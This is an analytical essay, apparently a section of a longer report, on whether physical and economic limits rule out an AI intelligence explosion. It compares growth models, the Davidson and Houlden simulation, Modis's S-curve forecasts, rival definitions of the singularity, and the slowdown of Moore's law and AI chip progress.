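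Ruling out an infinity is much easier than ruling out an explosion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study growth at least as fast as aIᵖ, with p greater than 1. Without a cap, the level becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

For the hyperbolic curve above, a is 0.5, p is 2 and I(0) is 1, so T is two years. Jafari and colleagues then treat limits on power, memory and communication as caps on the rate of improvement, and derive conditions under which those caps guarantee that the curve never becomes infinite. The capped hyperbolic curve also never becomes infinite, but it still grows 500,000-fold in two years and 12 minutes, so such a guarantee would do little to ease worries about the speed of AI progress.

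### Chalmers's and Bostrom's examples with a cap

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines work faster and faster, and notes that either could happen without the other. In his example combining the two, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent, and needs two years of its own working time to build the next, so infinitely many generations would be built in four years.

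Suppose machines can become at most about a million times as fast as the first generation. Twenty doublings multiply the speed by 1,048,576. The first n generations take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so the machines reach the speed limit about two minutes before the four years end. By then, their intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or only about 6.7. Two years of working time now pass in about a minute, so each further generation takes about a minute.

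At that point the growth of intelligence changes from hyperbolic to exponential, at 10 percent a minute. Intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the forty-ninth generation, 27 minutes after the four-year mark. Lower speed limits give these results:

| Speed limit | When machines reach it | Intelligence by then | Time per further generation | Hundredfold intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
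| 8 times | After 3.5 years | 1.3 times | 3 months | After 15 years |
| 1,024 times | 34 hours before four years | 2.6 times | 17 hours | 26 days after four years |
| 1,048,576 times | 2 minutes before four years | 6.7 times | 1 minute | 27 minutes after four years |

With no gain in speed, 49 generations would take 98 years. A limit of eight times postpones the hundredfold mark by 11 years, while a limit of about a thousand postpones it by less than a month. In this example, the height of the ceiling hardly matters unless it is low. The table assumes that machines could design, build and test a successor in as little as a minute, but manufacturing and experiments take too long for that.

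Chalmers accepts that physics prevents the infinity, but argues that speed and intelligence might both still reach their physical limits, far beyond human capacity, in a relatively short time. The capped example only partly supports this. Speed reaches its limit on schedule, when intelligence has barely begun to rise. Almost all the growth in intelligence comes afterwards, and depends on the 10 percent gains continuing at top speed.

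Ord treats the time per generation as the key quantity. He proves that when improvement comes in separate generations, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. If generations have a minimum length, no finite gain per generation is enough. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. He describes how growth could then start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, become exponential again at a machine pace once generations reach their minimum length, and finally level off as a logistic curve. The capped version of Chalmers's example goes through the second and third of these phases.

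Bostrom's model, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, behaves much like the capped hyperbolic curve. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his book, gives the general formula behind his thinking. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power, which is the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. The milestones that Thorstad reports for the 18-month model fit the equation

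dI/dt = (ln 2/18) × I(1 + I)

where t is in months and I starts at 1. In Bostrom's terms, the effort is a constant contribution from outside plus a growing one from the system itself, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − I/1000) caps intelligence at a thousand times its starting level. The first doubling still takes about seven and a half months. Intelligence reaches half the ceiling three days after the 18-month mark, and 99 percent of it about four days later. So the ceiling changes this forecast by roughly a week. A critic of the model would do better to question the assumption that machines become easier to improve as they become more intelligent.

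### A simulation in which returns fall

Davidson and Houlden use recent data on AI research instead of assuming a growth law of this kind. Their simulation begins when AI can fully automate AI research, which they define as being able to replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The amount of computing hardware then stays fixed, and only software improves. Software doubles whenever researchers find an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

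The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Software doubles, which takes the current doubling time.
2. The next doubling time equals the last one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. The value of r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches its ceiling.

Here r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, because better AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements; if r is below 1, each takes longer. The other number, p, measures how much adding researchers speeds up research, given that they partly duplicate one another's work. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes about 12 percent less time than the one before if r is 2.5, and about 23 percent more if r is 0.5.

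The third step makes the ceiling affect growth from the start, because returns fall by the same amount with every doubling. In this respect the simulation is closer to a Gompertz curve than to a logistic one. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings, and growth slows from then on. If r starts at 3.6, growth accelerates for 72 percent of the distance.

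Davidson and Houlden ran it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom for software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| Gain from parallel researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The headroom estimate comes from the comparison with human learning and the list of guessed improvements on it. The figure for r has a firmer starting point, which is Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 4 to allow for more capable models and improvements made after the main phase of training. They then lowered it to 1.7 because hardware stays fixed in their scenario, and to 1.2 because researchers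 will have used up some of the easier improvements by 2030.

The results measure AI progress in years at the recent pace, with each year equal to a tenfold increase in effective compute. In 57 percent of runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden round the main results to 60 and 20 percent, and say that nobody should take more than one significant figure seriously. Since they assume that software has supplied only half of recent progress, three years of overall progress means six years' worth of software improvement.

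Headroom affects the two main results differently. The simulation draws it uniformly from 6 to 16 OOMs, and each year of progress uses up one OOM. In 40 percent of runs, headroom is below 10 OOMs, so ten years of progress is impossible at any speed. About 30 percent of the remaining runs fit ten years of progress into one year. Every run has enough headroom for three years of progress, so the 43 percent that don't achieve that within a year are too slow.

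In three sample runs with 7, 10.5 and 14 years of headroom, growth accelerates for longer and levels off higher when there is more headroom. Davidson and Houlden estimate that fitting thirty years of progress into one would require about 30 orders of magnitude of software headroom, unless a radically new approach made such gains in efficiency unnecessary.

Headroom also affects r. The last adjustment to r, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that returns fall to zero over about 10 OOMs. Over 20 OOMs, the same adjustment would leave r at about 1.4. If the headroom is much larger, growth should therefore both last longer and start with better returns. Davidson accepts that the range for headroom is too narrow, and extending it upwards would make the most extreme outcomes more likely.

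One variant of the simulation starts earlier, with AI that only gradually takes over research, and so uses higher values for both headroom (9 to 19 OOMs) and r (0.57 to 5.1). The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years almost doubles, to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden say their overall conclusion survives, which is fair for the three-year figure but less so for the ten-year figure.

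How returns fall is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, perhaps because further improvements need huge experiments that a fixed stock of hardware can't run. Or returns might stay close to their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. The headroom is the same in both cases, but the speeds would be very different, for the same reason that they differ between the Gompertz and logistic curves.

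The simulation also favours fast growth by assuming that enough extra research labour can always make up for a shortage of computing for experiments. If some experiments are indispensable, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an explosion in software alone would bring more than one order of magnitude of progress in algorithms. Other assumptions probably make the forecast too cautious, especially the assumption that AI companies add no hardware once research is automated.

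Ord raises a different problem, that models of this family describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. In the simulation, doubling the software has the same effect as doubling the number of copies of the same researcher. Ord suggests treating such models as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he adds that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled.

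These weaknesses make the percentages much less reliable than they look. The simulation is still useful because it shows that several years' worth of progress could happen in one year even with a finite ceiling and steadily falling returns. Ruling that out would require evidence that r is already well below 1, or that the initial speed-up will be small.

### Modis's S-curve argument

In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), the forecaster Theodore Modis tries to infer a nearby ceiling from the shape of growth. He argues that every exponential curve describing a real growth process is part of a logistic curve. He is criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity in the middle of this century and wrote of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. According to Modis, the knee can be no higher than about 13 percent of the way to the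 ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that growth after the knee can add only about one order of magnitude to what came before.

The first step is reasonable as a rule of thumb, although real processes can also level off along a Gompertz curve or some other shape. The arithmetic is also right, since a level at 13 percent of its ceiling can grow by a factor of 7.7. At that level, a logistic curve has lost 13 percent of its initial growth rate, and a pure exponential with the same start would be about 15 percent higher. So 13 percent is a sensible estimate of where the two curves visibly diverge.

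Growth can look explosive long before that point. An exponential curve has no particular place where it takes off, but on an ordinary graph it always seems to do so during the last few doublings shown, wherever the graph ends. On a graph of the first ten years of the logistic curve with a ceiling of a million, growth appears to take off in year seven or eight, when it has covered less than 0.03 percent of the distance to the ceiling. We therefore can't tell from how explosive growth looks whether it may have one order of magnitude left or thirty.

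In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) uses 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he first compiled around 2002. He assumes that all were equally important and that the complexity each one added is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He then fits a logistic curve and an exponential curve to the running total of complexity.

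The two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates, but their forecasts are very different. After the last milestone, around 1990, the exponential predicted five more in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic predicts the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis says that nothing since 1990 compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and takes this as support for the logistic curve.

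The missing milestones count against that particular exponential, under which history-making events would soon have arrived every few months. They are much weaker evidence for the logistic curve, because any slower pattern of growth would also have produced fewer milestones. The test also depends on one person's judgement of what counts as a milestone. His definition of complexity measures how often history changes course, which need not have the same ceiling as machine intelligence or computing power.

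### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Modis's logistic curve puts the year 1990 at 50.1 percent of the ceiling, almost exactly halfway. That is a suspicious result, because forecasters who fit S-curves to incomplete data tend to find that the turning point is close to the present. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. They write S-shaped growth in the general form

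dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. For logistic growth H is 1 − y/L, with L as the ceiling. While y is small, H is almost exactly 1, so early data reveal k very well and H hardly at all. But it is H that determines where the ceiling lies.

In some cases early data contain no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a damping term that stays at exactly 1 until the growing quantity reaches half the ceiling, then starts to fall. Up to that point the curve is a pure exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from this period could not distinguish one ceiling from another.

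Detecting a logistic curve's ceiling early requires extremely precise data. After ten years, the logistic curve with a ceiling of a million stands at 1,023, and an exponential without a ceiling stands at 1,024. A forecaster who could measure the level to within 10 percent would notice no difference until about year 17, when only about three doublings remained below the ceiling. Published estimates of how fast AI software improves differ by far more than 10 percent.

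A slowdown is hard to interpret even when it is clearly visible. Suppose that a quantity has grown a thousandfold and its relative growth rate has halved. If the curve is logistic, the quantity has reached half its ceiling, so the ceiling is about 2,000 times the starting value. If it is a Gompertz curve, the ceiling is a million times the starting value. The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, although they fit the same data.

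Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster could estimate the ceiling when the curve really is logistic. They took five noisy measurements before the turning point, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when the forecaster didn't know the growth rate in advance and 1.04 when the forecaster did. They warn that any single estimate would be far less certain than the average. The test also made the task easier by having the forecaster start from the assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

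Real forecasts have gone badly wrong in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A peer-reviewed study published in July 2020 forecast that new cases of COVID-19 would peak that October and that total infections would reach about 14 million. By September 2021, Sandberg and colleagues report, the true total was already at least ten times as high.

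AI forecasters have made the same mistake. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Wharton team that fitted several curves to METR's graph of AI capabilities in early 2026 and forecast how it would continue. The next model released did not match the forecast. The post accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but points out that the bend need not come when someone analyses the curve.

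Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, provided damping builds up at least in proportion to growth. If damping starts early, as on a Gompertz curve, the estimate may instead be an upper bound. They also pass on Modis's precaution of fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

None of this helps show that fast growth will continue. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, and using the result to test for a runaway. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards an infinity, because such growth depends on what happens at every higher level. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent might look like the beginning of a hyperbola, but if the pattern continued, growth would keep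 accelerating without the level ever becoming infinite.

A better way to find a ceiling is to derive it from something other than the growth curve. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, so epidemiologists know one upper limit before the first case. Landauer's bound similarly limits the energy efficiency of chips that erase information, but software has no equivalent. Even a known ceiling doesn't determine how quickly growth approaches it. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that share a ceiling and are identical up to the halfway point, but cover the second half at very different speeds.

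## Whether growth that levels off is still an explosion

Any ceiling on machine intelligence would rule out growth to infinity, but only a low ceiling would rule out an intelligence explosion as most people who predict one understand it. Suppose that machine intelligence rose from the human level to a thousand times that level in two years, and then never rose again. Most of these people would say that they had been right, although someone who uses "singularity" to mean growth to infinity would say that none had happened.

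### What different authors require

The word "singularity" came into this subject as a metaphor. Chalmers traces it to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. Ulam and John von Neumann had discussed how technology was changing faster and faster, and seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". Vinge took up the word in 1983, and people have since used it for several different things. Chalmers distinguishes three senses:

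- **Loose:** technology changes ever more rapidly, with unpredictable consequences.
- **Very strict:** speed and intelligence become infinite at some point in time.
- **Core:** intelligence explodes in the way Good described, with machines designing better machines, whether or not they also become faster and whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Chalmers uses the core sense, which he describes in his reply to commentators as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. That definition specifies the level reached, the speed and the mechanism, but not what happens afterwards. He says physics rules out unlimited growth of the strict kind if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, and that such growth would be impossible even in a classical universe if its energy were finite.

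Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise to far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. He thinks physics probably prevents a singularity. But he argues that present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would come reasonably close to one. If engineering problems stopped the process much earlier, he would compare the result to a phase transition, or something less spectacular.

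Thorstad sets a more demanding standard. He requires the general intelligence of machines to grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history, which excludes linear and logarithmic growth. He also warns that many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then revert to "calmer" patterns such as logistic growth, as population did. But his definition requires fast growth to last only until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny, so a logistic curve that starts to slow after that point still qualifies.

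*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), gives the most specific figure for how far intelligence must rise to count as an explosion: from human level (1H) to between 100H and 1,000H. At 1,000H, if the whole gain were in speed of thought, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Loosemore and Goertzel measure time from when an AI capable of AI research begins work in a laboratory, so the years spent developing that AI don't count. They set no time limit, and say that even a rise lasting a century would be "an explosion of sorts" because it would leave the world very different for the rest of history. If someone insisted on a millionfold or trillionfold increase, they say, no analysis could yet reach a sensible conclusion.

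Muehlhauser (2012), answering McDermott's doubts about an explosion, asks for still less. A program must merely improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

None of these authors requires growth to become infinite to count as an explosion. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, even though quantities in many of the models do. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If each generation of AI takes a year to build and adds the square of the present level, starting from 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Intelligence grows more than three-millionfold in five years, yet it is still finite in every later year. If the same rule worked continuously instead of once a year, the level would become infinite after one year. Only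 the continuous version has a strict singularity, but both produce an explosion.

### A hundred steps instead of infinitely many

Chalmers anticipates the objection that his proportionality thesis could not hold forever. He points out that his argument also works if the thesis holds for only a limited number of steps, say a hundred, provided those steps are enough to reach superintelligence. He suggests a hundred times the human level as a possible threshold, as long as that is a large difference by ordinary standards on the scale used.

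The gain needed at each step is then modest. Over a hundred steps, gains of 4.7 percent each multiply intelligence by a hundred, gains of 7.2 percent by a thousand, and gains of 10 percent by about 13,800.

This allows intelligence to improve less than the ability that drives the process. Chalmers considers a version in which machines use their design ability to improve that same ability, and another ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improves along with it. In his example, a thousandfold gain in design ability produces only a hundredfold gain in the other. If design ability grows 10 percent per step, the thousandfold gain takes 73 steps.

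So a limit defeats this argument only if it is low. A ceiling at 200 times the human level would eventually stop the chain, but only after it had reached 100 times that level. Some supporters include limits in their account. *Intelligence explosion*, an online reference entry, describes a "hard takeoff" as a surge that creates superintelligence before it reaches physical limits, and a "soft takeoff" as differing only in how quickly it reaches them.

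The reply answers the argument that there can be no explosion because growth must end. It is weaker against the view that the ceiling on intelligence is close to the human level. Even if computing can grow a great deal before reaching its physical limits, that growth might bring only a small increase in intelligence. The reply also doesn't show that each of the hundred steps would succeed.

### Hard cases

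The definitions are easiest to compare in cases where the growth in intelligence is large or fast but not both. In the table, intelligence starts at the human level and machines do the work of improving it. For Chalmers, "far above human" means a hundred times the human level and "soon" means within decades. Hutter and Thorstad give no exact threshold for speed, so it is uncertain how their definitions classify some of the cases.

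| Case | Strict singularity? | Chalmers | Hutter | Thorstad | Loosemore and Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 3 times human level in a month, then stops | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Grows 2% a year towards a ceiling of a million times human level | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Rises a thousandfold in two years, then stops | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if growth accelerates | Yes |
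| Three S-curves in succession, each tenfold and lasting five years | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Three S-curves in succession, each tenfold and lasting a century | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The rise to three times the human level is very fast, but it covers only about half an order of magnitude. It could still change the world, especially if there were millions of copies of the machine. Nobody in the table would call it an explosion, because the machines would not be far ahead of people in the sense these authors mean.

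At 2 percent growth a year, intelligence would take 233 years to reach a hundred times the human level and, as Thorstad notes, almost 350 to reach a thousand times. If growth were logistic with a very high ceiling, removing the ceiling would bring the thousandfold mark forward by less than three weeks. A sceptic who expects growth this slow therefore concedes almost nothing by accepting such a ceiling.

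The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar case in response to Chalmers. He argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence anyway, given enough time. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timescale. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which adds up to 90 points in 300 years. That might take people beyond the most intelligent alive today, but the gain is nowhere near the difference between a human and a mouse. Chalmers therefore doesn't think it is enough to reach a very high level of intelligence eventually, although Loosemore and Goertzel are less strict about timing.

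The thousandfold rise in two years meets every definition except the strict one, though whether it meets Thorstad's depends on the pattern of growth. If the rise were exponential, intelligence would double about every 2.4 months, which would satisfy his condition. If it were linear, intelligence would increase by about 42 times the human level every month and reach the same level on the same day, but Thorstad's definition would exclude it because linear growth does not accelerate. This seems to be an accident of the wording. He requires acceleration because slower kinds of growth normally fail to bring about a break in history, but in this case linear growth would bring one about.

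Successive S-curves are probably the most realistic case. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to find new methods on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, rather than a single method to lead all the way there. Each method might follow its own S-curve, with the next one taking over as the previous one levels off. An analyst who saw only the first curve would correctly predict that it would flatten, but might wrongly conclude that progress was over.

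Whether the sequence is an explosion depends on how long it takes. If each of three curves brings a tenfold rise in five years, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 15 years, an average of 58 percent a year. If each curve takes a century, the average is 2.3 percent a year. Thorstad might object that growth in the faster sequence was not sustained, because it paused between curves. He might also object that it was too slow, since he says most authors mean growth faster than a doubling every two years. The machines would still be a thousand times more intelligent than people within half a working lifetime.

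### Height and time decide the verdict

Whether growth is an explosion depends much more on its speed than on whether it eventually levels off. Take a logistic curve that starts at the human level and has a ceiling of a thousand times that level. If it doubles every 37 days at first, it reaches half its ceiling in a year. If it doubles every century at first, it takes a thousand years. The two curves have the same shape, including the way they approach the ceiling, so only the difference in speed makes the first an explosion and the second not.

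We can also shrink every gain on the faster curve so that it ends at 3 instead of 1,000. The curve then rises and levels off at exactly the same times, but it is no longer an explosion. Now suppose that intelligence has already risen a thousandfold in two years. Whether it then stops at once, doubles once more over a decade, or keeps rising slowly for ever, the thousandfold rise has still happened.

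The shape of the curve affects whether growth counts as an explosion only by changing how long the rise takes. This matters when the level that counts as far above human is close to the ceiling. Suppose that the threshold is 100, the ceiling is 110, and intelligence starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. Without a ceiling, it would reach the threshold in 6.6 years. With logistic growth it would take about 10 years, and on a Gompertz curve, which starts to slow from the beginning, about 26. All of these are within decades, but the last would fail a stricter time limit that the first would pass.

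The speed of growth also depends on whose clock measures it. Hutter imagines a virtual world that speeds up together with everyone in it. Suppose the machines in that world ran a thousand times as fast as people while their intelligence rose a thousandfold over two calendar years. People would see an explosion, but the machines would experience 2,000 years of slow progress, at about 0.35 percent a year. Calendar time is the relevant measure for most of the argument because people have to respond to the machines in calendar time.

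That is also why doubling time matters so much in practice. Loosemore and Goertzel compare a first human-level AI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. If those rates continued, a hundredfold rise would take the first about 33 years and the second about 13 months. Governments and companies would have time to adapt to the first but very little time to adapt to the second. Yet Loosemore and Goertzel think a fairly minor difference could determine which happens, such as whether the AI needs an expensive supercomputer or runs on ordinary hardware.

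### Where the dispute is only verbal

Some disagreements about explosions disappear once each side states a level and a date. If two people both expect a thousandfold rise over a century, they have made the same forecast, even if one calls it an explosion and the other steady progress. That growth, about 7 percent a year, would fall outside Chalmers's timescale but count as an explosion of sorts for Loosemore and Goertzel. The book version of their essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), includes a critic's remark that the length of the "short time" is undefined. The complaint is fair, because a prediction that allows any length of time can hardly be wrong about speed.

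Another verbal dispute concerns speed of thought. Suppose a machine thinks exactly like a person but a thousand times faster. Loosemore and Goertzel count this as greater intelligence, so it could meet their target of 1,000H. Chalmers would call the change a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. All three could agree about everything the machine can do and still disagree about whether its intelligence had exploded.

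Hutter's "phase transition" is also partly a matter of wording. He borrows the idea from Hanson, who studied how long the world economy took to double in different eras. Hutter quotes doubling times of 250,000 years before farming, 900 years in the agricultural era and 15 years since industrialisation. Hanson suggested that superhuman machines might shorten this to a month or even a week. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow a thousandfold in ten months. Most people would call that an explosion, but it would be an explosion in output. An economy could grow that fast by making more machines of the same intelligence, so economic growth and an intelligence explosion differ in more than wording.

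The dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad is also mainly about substance rather than wording. Even if they both defined an explosion as reaching a hundred times the human level within thirty years, they would disagree about how likely it was, because Thorstad rejects the evidence for the proportionality thesis.

### Who has to prove what

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the prediction, because high physical limits leave room for an explosion but don't show that one will occur. Thorstad argues that defenders must do more than show that very fast growth is physically possible, or that present evidence fails to rule it out. He treats the prediction as an extraordinary claim, meaning one that starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence before anyone should find it likely.

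A distant ceiling does count as evidence, though often only weakly. An explosion requires enough room, so learning that the room exists raises its probability according to a simple rule:

P(explosion, given enough room) = P(explosion) / P(enough room)

If someone gives an explosion a 2 percent chance and then learns that the physical limits are distant enough to allow one, how much they should raise that estimate depends on what they expected. If they were already 80 percent sure that the limits were distant enough, they should raise it only to 2.5 percent. If they had thought this only 10 percent likely, they should raise it to 20 percent. The finding therefore matters mainly to people who had expected the limits to be close.

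A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that makes the same point. As Chalmers reports it, if we taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and so on, leading to a "teaching explosion". There is surely room for better teaching, yet few people would expect such an explosion. Chalmers replies that we may not know how to produce a superteacher, that being 10 percent better at teaching may not make one's pupils 10 percent better teachers, and that the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. AI may well differ in all these ways, but those who defend the intelligence explosion argument have to show that it does.

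Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* says that more distant limits would make an explosion bigger and faster, but that whether one is likely depends on whether progress accelerates once AI has fully automated the relevant work. It uses evidence about diminishing returns to research to assess whether progress would accelerate. Showing that the limits are distant is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is likely.

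Bolder predictions also need more evidence. A hundredfold rise in thirty years requires growth of only 17 percent a year, and a thousandfold rise requires 26 percent. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41 percent a year while Moore's law held, so the growth rate in Chalmers's version is not extraordinary for a technology. Its unusual claim is that intelligence itself, measured on a scale that fits ordinary judgements, could grow that fast for decades. A takeoff within days needs much stronger evidence, because it also requires a growth rate that hardly any technology has sustained.

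Chalmers requires defenders to argue that no obstacle will stop the process, and opponents to say which obstacle they expect. The second requirement is reasonable for opponents who predict that physics will prevent an explosion, but it asks too much of those who merely find the evidence insufficient, since they have made no prediction.

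## Physical constraints that could slow growth soon

A sceptic doesn't need a fundamental limit to explain what will prevent an intelligence explosion. Training a large AI model takes months and building a chip factory takes years, and both would take just as long if Landauer's bound were a trillion times lower. Such delays and costs directly affect the pace of growth, and Moore's law shows how much they can matter.

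### How Moore's law slowed

For decades, smaller transistors ran faster without making chips hotter. The heat from each square millimetre of a chip is roughly NCV²f, where N is the number of transistors in that area, C is the capacitance of each, V is the voltage and f is the number of times they switch per second. When engineers shrank every dimension by a factor of s, N rose by a factor of s², while C and V each fell by a factor of s. Engineers could then raise f by a factor of s without increasing the heat, because s² × (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1.

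This stopped working in the early 2000s because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With V fixed, the same shrink multiplies the heat by s². Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area and running them correspondingly faster would have doubled the heat, so manufacturers stopped raising the speed. A 2023 analysis in the magazine Asterisk of what might follow Moore's law reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

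Moore's original observation concerned the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor. According to Asterisk, that price stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, although the number of transistors per chip has kept growing. Manufacturers draw circuits with ultraviolet light, which cannot produce details much smaller than half its wavelength, and the machines that use shorter wavelengths are extremely expensive. A leading chip factory now costs tens of billions of dollars. Asterisk expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030, partly because of the limits of ultraviolet light and partly because random heat motion would start to flip transistors with gates shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres.

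Chip research also became less productive. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that chip makers needed eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

This figure, which sceptics often cite, also supports the opposite view. The number of transistors doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings in the number of transistors. Forethought gives the same ratio for computing power per dollar. If AI took over chip research, and twice as much computing power supplied twice as much research effort, any ratio above one would make progress accelerate. Forethought expects that the ratio would then probably still be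 above one, but lower than five because thinking is only part of chip research and chips are getting closer to their limits.

All this happened very far from the fundamental limits. The doubling time for energy efficiency lengthened from 1.5 to 2.7 years around 2000. Chips have since become almost 3 orders of magnitude more efficient, and NVIDIA's Rubin site is still more than 6 orders of magnitude short of Landauer's bound, so progress slowed with roughly 9 or 10 orders of magnitude left. That estimate mixes ordinary processors with AI chips, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a billion to change the conclusion. In 2000, the distance between chips and Landauer's bound would have given no warning of the slowdown.

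### Why AI computing kept growing

AI escaped most of the effects because its calculations are unusually repetitive. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so designers can leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs. Asterisk notes that Google's third-generation AI chips performed two to four times as many operations per second as a widely used NVIDIA chip, despite having larger transistors. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that AI chips' performance grows 36 percent a year and credits both better manufacturing and specialised design.

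Companies also bought far more chips. Epoch AI has estimated how much companies spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and how much computing power each dollar bought. It measures computing power as a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so halving a chip's precision to double its speed doesn't change the result.

| | First quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2025 | Increase |
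|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16 times |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power bought | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² | 40 times |

Total AI computing grew by 1.6 orders of magnitude, 1.2 of which came from companies spending more on it.

Spending on AI chips has grown about 2.7-fold a year, and another seven years at that rate would bring annual spending above the present output of the entire world economy. Unless AI itself makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast, this growth must slow well before then. This is probably the safest prediction a sceptic can make about AI hardware, and it doesn't depend on any law of physics.

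The resulting slowdown could be mild, however. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, to software. If spending stopped rising but software and performance per dollar kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would grow by about two-thirds of an order of magnitude a year. A thousandfold increase would then take four and a half years instead of three. The slowdown would be worse if software progress depends on having more chips for experiments, or if chips stopped improving.

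### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, believes that chips have indeed stopped improving in any way that matters. He is an expert on running AI models with fewer bits per number. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, explains that he left this field in 2024, partly because research on efficiency was bringing diminishing returns. He had published a much broader argument in December 2025, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*:

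1. A computer has to move data to the place where it does the calculation, and the cost of moving data rises steeply with distance.
2. Smaller transistors make calculation much cheaper but help memory less. Engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.
3. The performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and a reduction from 16 bits per number to 8 and then 4.
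4. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack or data centre will run out in 2026 or 2027.
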